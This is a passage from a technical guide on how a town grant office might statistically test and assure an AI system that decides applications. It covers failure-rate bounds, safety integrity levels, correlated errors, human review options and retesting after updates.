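A reasoning model may already have reached a different conclusion by the time the module returns a verdict. Li, Shi and Li (2026) studied a similar conflict in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. They edited a passage, for example by changing a celebrity's birthplace, and had a model reason from the edited version. Then they restored the original passage and asked for the final answer. In one setup, the model continued from its old reasoning. In the other, it received a new request containing the question, the old reasoning and the passage, in that order.

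| Model | Accuracy gained from the reasoning, continuing / new request | Answers that followed the current passage, continuing / new request |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 / 4.7 points | 24.0% / 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.2 / 8.3 points | 13.6% / 74.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.6 / 3.7 points | 14.1% / 60.1% |

The first column comes from cases where the passage and the reasoning agreed, and the second from cases where they conflicted. Deleting the reasoning lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both arrangements, so a deletion test would have shown little difference between them. Only the conflict test showed that a model continuing from its old reasoning mostly repeated its outdated conclusion. In two of the three models, most of the improvement came from putting the passage last. Telling the model to verify its old reasoning did not fix the problem, but having it reason again from the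 current passage usually did.

The design lesson probably applies to verdicts too, although they differ from passages about celebrities. If a model has to write the letter, the office should give it the verdict at the end of a new request that leaves out any earlier reasoning about the case. The office should then test this arrangement with planted verdicts, because even gpt-oss-20b failed to follow the current passage in 22 percent of conflicts. The approval or refusal itself should still come straight from the verdict.

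## Judging whether the tests justify trust

The tests so far give the grant office an error count for each link between the question and the answer. To decide whether those counts are low enough, the office needs to know how many wrong answers it can tolerate and how strongly a given number of tests supports a claim about future answers.

### Set the tolerable failure rate before testing

The office should set its limit before it sees any results, because it is easy to find reasons why a rate one has already measured is acceptable. The limit depends on the harm a wrong answer does and on the number of answers:

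tolerable rate = harm the town accepts per year / (answers per year × average harm per wrong answer)

Suppose a wrong decision costs €2,000 on average, including money paid to the wrong person or not paid to the right one, and the cost of the appeal. If the town accepts €20,000 in such costs a year over 10,000 decisions, the tolerable error rate is 20,000 / (10,000 × 2,000) = 0.001, or ten wrong letters a year.

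An average can hide rare disasters. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also measure risk as probability times expected severity, but warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. If a wrong refusal could make someone lose their home, the office should set a separate, much lower limit for that kind of error.

It also has to define a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts incidents by multiplying the number of answers by the failure probability. In its tests, a GPT-OSS model wrote gibberish in 6.10 percent of answers and a Gemma model almost never did, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14 percent. So the comparison depended on which of these counted as failures. For the grant office, a failure is a letter that wrongly approves or refuses. Referring a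 file to a clerk takes time but isn't a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose the system's true failure rate is p and its failures are independent. The chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a run without failures, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, then the failure rate is at most about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

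The office's target of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. A target of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000, and 1 in a billion needs about 3 billion.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this reasoning to a system that translates English into a formal design language. All 604 test cases eventually produced output that conformed to the language, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5 percent. But this bound covers only conformance, not whether the output is faithful to the English.

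A good system will often fail a test plan that allows no errors. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit. In the office's case that would be 1 in 2,000, and such a system would get through 3,000 tests without an error only 22 percent of the time. A plan that allows up to 12 errors in about 19,400 tests also supports the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the same system would pass it about four times in five.

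The office must choose the plan in advance, because the 95 percent no longer holds if the office keeps testing until the results look good. If the developers fix an error halfway through, the count starts again. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

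### Representative and adversarial test cases

The rule of three works only if the test cases resemble the ones the system will handle in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates acceptance testing, which uses representative cases to estimate how often a system will fail, from debug testing, which uses hard or suspicious cases to find faults. Most of the tests in earlier sections, such as misplaced brackets, planted verdicts and near misses, are debug tests. They help find faults to fix, but their failure rates are a poor guide to how often the system will fail in ordinary use.

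The number of faults is just as poor a guide. In a study of large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

The office can use hard cases to estimate the failure rate if it weights them by how common they are. Suppose 2 percent of letters describe someone who moved away and came back. The office tests 1,000 of these and finds 60 errors, then tests 1,000 ordinary letters and finds one. The raw error rate is about 3 percent, but the estimate for real use is

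0.02 × 6% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.22%

If such letters became 5 percent of the total, the rate would rise to about 0.4 percent without any change to the system. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) handles this uncertainty by dividing cases into groups of similar difficulty and using a range of possible shares for each group, because a short log of past use isn't enough to estimate the shares precisely.

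Weighting can greatly reduce the number of tests needed when failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. For one problem, about 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which a certain fraction was 2/7. The method estimates where failures concentrate, tests those inputs more often, and weights each failure by P/Q, where P is the input's probability in normal use and Q is its probability in the test. In the best case, this cut the number of tests 156-fold. It also distinguished between two models that both had over 99.9 percent accuracy on the same problem, with failure rates of 0.0254 and 0.0614 percent. The study used small models and problems with known answers, so the reduction would probably be smaller for applicants' letters.

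Repeating a test is not the same as adding one. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small Gemma model failed in about 5.5 percent of runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and testing each prompt only a few times made the risk look too low. It is therefore worth running each letter several times, but 2,000 letters run five times each don't amount to 10,000 independent tests. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same letter and m the number of runs, the equivalent number of independent tests is

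n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n = 10,000, m = 5 and ρ = 0.8, this is about 2,400.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that models often failed to repeat their successes. Over 24 months of releases, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Newer models may have changed this, but a buyer can't assume so.

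The test set's answer key needs checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of one benchmark's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. If clerks mislabel 0.5 percent of the test letters, the office can't measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent. A second clerk should at least review every letter on which the system and the first clerk disagree.

### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

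Civil aviation has long required critical equipment to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not absurdly strict.

It is hard to show that a system meets a strict reliability target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

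Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person with no prior opinion should believe after t hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance of another t hours without one is

t / (t + t) = ½

By the same reasoning, 10,000 test letters without an error would give the office about even odds of a full year without one. Strong prior evidence would improve the odds, but someone has to justify it. A developer's good record with earlier products helps only a little, because there are seldom many earlier products and the new one always differs from them.

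Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem either. Frequent failures appear first, so each later improvement takes longer. In one data set from a command-and-control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

How much this matters for a reasoning module depends on the link being tested. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that get few inputs and that people can test quickly. The grant office's solver is such a system. If one test takes a millisecond, 3 billion tests take 35 days, and a certificate or a brute-force check can supply the right answer each time. Translation takes much longer to test because a person has to decide what each letter means. At five minutes per letter, 30,000 letters would take 2,500 hours of clerks' time, and testing 3 billion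 would be infeasible.

Littlewood and Strigini observe the same shift more generally in their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers allow far more testing, so the main doubts now concern whether the testing equipment works and whether the expected answers are correct. They also complain that others credit them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, when they argued only that limits exist and vary by system.

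Proof can provide assurance that testing cannot, but only about the formal description of a system. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The verified compiler stages and certificate checkers described earlier suggest that a few now exist, but nobody has a comparable proof that a system reads a letter correctly.

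### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, sorts targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). One set of bands is for equipment that acts on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and the other is for equipment that runs continuously. The table also lists how much failure-free testing would support the weakest rate in each band, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate it:

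| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed (95%) | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

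The office's target lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A grant decision isn't a safety function, so this is only a point of comparison, but it shows that a modest-sounding target is demanding by industrial standards. The last figure in the table is about 34,000 years.

A vendor's SIL label is also weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the standard recommends development methods for software but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the software's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" in 2011 that the standard's users still didn't agree on what following those methods proves. For comparison, under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

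### How errors add up

If any link fails, the answer may be wrong, so

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(translation fails) + P(solver fails) + P(reporting fails)

This is true whether or not the failures are related. An example from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) shows how one component can account for most of a system's failure probability. An industrial shutdown system has pressure sensors, a logic solver and valves. Their failure probabilities per demand are 0.000236, 0.0000019 and 0.00105, which add up to about 0.0013. The valves contribute 81 percent of the total and the logic solver about 0.15 percent, so a better logic solver would barely reduce it.

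Errors also compound over the steps of a single task. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and the steps fail independently, the chance of getting 50 steps right is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. For all 50 to be right 99.9 percent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 50,000 tries. A checker that rejects every invalid step prevents this inside the module, but errors still compound in the translation. A translator that misreads 0.15 percent of facts gets about 0.6 percent of four-fact applications wrong, and about 6 percent of 40-fact rulebooks.

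A long chain of steps is less likely to fail when its errors are correlated. If the same 1 percent of files went wrong at every step, 99 percent would come through all 50 steps correctly. But correlation can make a second component useless for catching the first one's mistakes. Suppose two translators each misread 0.6 percent of letters, and the system acts only when they agree. Both would misread the same letter about once in 28,000 letters if their errors were independent, but about once in 167 if they failed on the same difficult letters. The second translator would then catch none of the first one's mistakes.

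Software components tend not to fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Pan and colleagues cite similar results for AI agents that share a model, and advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently.

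### The grant office's results

Suppose the office tests each link on representative cases and counts a translation as wrong only if it changes the decision. The upper bound for translation is the error rate at which 2,000 cases would produce 12 or fewer errors only 5 percent of the time.

| Link | Tests | Failures | Observed rate | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 0.97% |
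| Solver | 30,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Reporting | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Total | | | 0.6% | 1.08% |

The system misses its 0.1 percent target by a factor of almost 11, and translation is the cause. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the miss, since even the lower 95 percent bound on translation errors, 0.35 percent, is above the target. Another 270,000 clean solver tests would reduce the total only from 1.08 to 1.07 percent.

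Reporting produced no failures, but 3,000 tests can rule out only failure rates above 0.1 percent, which leaves no room in the target for failures elsewhere. The office could run ten times as many tests, but enforcing correct reporting would be cheaper and would leave almost nothing that could fail.

Adding the three bounds is a rough method. Each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85 percent. But *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. Neither effect is large enough to close an 11-fold gap. If the gap were smaller, the office should test the whole system from letter to decision. About 3,000 applications without a wrong decision would support the target directly, although a failure would not show which link caused it.

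### Accept, restrict, review or reject

Suppose the office adopts enforcement, which leaves an upper bound of 0.98 percent. It then has four choices:

| Choice | Wrong letters a year: best estimate | Upper bound | Work left for clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the system as it is | 60 | 98 | Appeals |
| Restrict it to simpler letters | 10 | 32 | 1,500 full decisions |
| Have a clerk check the facts in every file | 3 | 6 | 10,000 short checks |
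| Reject it | The clerks' own errors | Unknown until measured | 10,000 full decisions |

The second row assumes that 10 of the 12 errors came from the 300 test letters that described a break in residence. Without those letters, there were 2 errors in 1,700. This rate still misses the target, and it is too favourable an estimate because the office chose the restriction after seeing which letters failed. The office would need to test the restricted system on new letters. It could go further and replace the letter with a form on which applicants tick boxes for R, E, O and G. That would remove most of the translation, though applicants could tick the wrong box.

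The third row assumes that clerks catch 95 percent of wrong translations. The office can check this by planting errors in the files. If clerks catch all of 60 planted errors, the rule of three implies that they probably miss at most 5 percent. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, because a letter that a model mistranslates may well confuse a clerk too. Clerks may also stop looking carefully when only one file in 167 has an error, so the office should keep planting errors after the system goes live.

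Reviewing only the files on which the model is unsure would take less work. The office would first have to show that the model is unsure when its translations are wrong, because Rabanser and colleagues found that models' ability to tell their successes from their failures had not consistently improved.

Rejecting the system makes sense only if the clerks do better. If they wrongly decide 2 percent of files, even the unrestricted system would cut errors by more than two thirds, and the town should ask whether its target was realistic. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about surgical robots, which could reduce risk with only moderate reliability because human surgeons also fail. The office should compare best estimates for both the system and the clerks. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a cautious upper bound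 in a further decision can lead to a bad choice. Here it could lead the office to reject a system that is better than its clerks.

Given these numbers, the office should probably use the system with enforcement and have a clerk check the facts. An office without enough clerks to do this would do better with the form than with the letters.

### Who should do the verifying

A separate tester helps only if it makes different mistakes from the developer, as with the 27 versions of one program. An outside firm that grades translations with the same language model the developer uses, or takes its correct answers from the developer's formula, would probably repeat the developer's mistakes.

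For the grant office, a useful tester would write the answer key from the town's rule and test with letters the vendor has never seen. Any model or checker used for grading should be one the vendor didn't use in training. The tester's pay should not depend on the result.

Ladkin and Littlewood give an example of what outsiders can find. A developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that its software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

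### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use, together with the evidence and the assumptions behind it. Pan and colleagues list the elements of one for reliability. The grant office's might look like this:

| Element | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Decide applications under the original grant rule |
| Operating conditions | Letters in English; cases about caring duties go to a clerk |
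| Failure | A letter that wrongly approves or refuses |
| Measure and target | At most 1 wrong letter in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence |
| Tests | Counts for each link, planted errors, the source of the correct answers, and the exact versions tested |
| Monitoring | Clerks decide 250 random files a month without seeing the system's answer |
| Limits | Known gaps, such as letters that several people wrote together |

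Ladkin and Littlewood add that the case must justify the statistics by showing that the tests detected every failure and that future inputs will have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. For example, some software has a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on, and a new user who sends that combination will see failures that never appeared in the old records.

The assumptions can matter more than the test counts. Let A be the statement that all the assumptions hold. If we cautiously suppose that the system fails whenever they don't,

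P(failure) ≤ P(failure given A) + P(not A)

With a clerk's check, the first term is about 0.06 percent. If there is a 1 percent chance that the test letters were unrepresentative, the second term is far larger, and testing another 100,000 letters from the same source would not reduce it. This bound is very pessimistic, since one wrong assumption rarely makes a system fail on every case. But it helps identify when checking the source of the tests would be more useful than adding more.

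### What to retest after an update

Test results apply to the version that produced them. Pan and colleagues write that evidence expires when the model, the documents it uses or its tools change, and advise retesting the affected parts. One benefit of a separate module is that a change to one link often leaves the evidence for the others intact:

| What changes | What to repeat | What still stands |
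|---|---|---|
| The translating model or its prompt | All translation tests, on some new letters, and a test of the whole system | Solver and reporting tests |
| The solver or checker | Solver tests, damaged certificates, and a recheck of stored certificates | Translation tests, if the formal language is the same |
| The town's rule | Expert review of the formula, near misses, and translation of any new facts | Most solver tests |
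| The letter templates | All three outcomes, from verdict to printed letter | Translation and solver tests |
| The applicants or how they write | Translation tests on a new representative sample | Solver and reporting tests |

The shift in the last row is easy to miss because nobody has changed the software. The monthly sample of 250 files, or 3,000 a year, should eventually reveal it.

A company that hosts a model may also update it without telling its customers. The office can check for resulting errors by having the system translate the same 300 letters every night, choosing letters it has always read correctly. If an update made the model misread 1 percent of such letters, the office would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one error that night. The office should keep these letters out of its formal tests, because developers who repeatedly fix whatever fails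 on them will eventually have a system that does better on those 300 letters than on any others.
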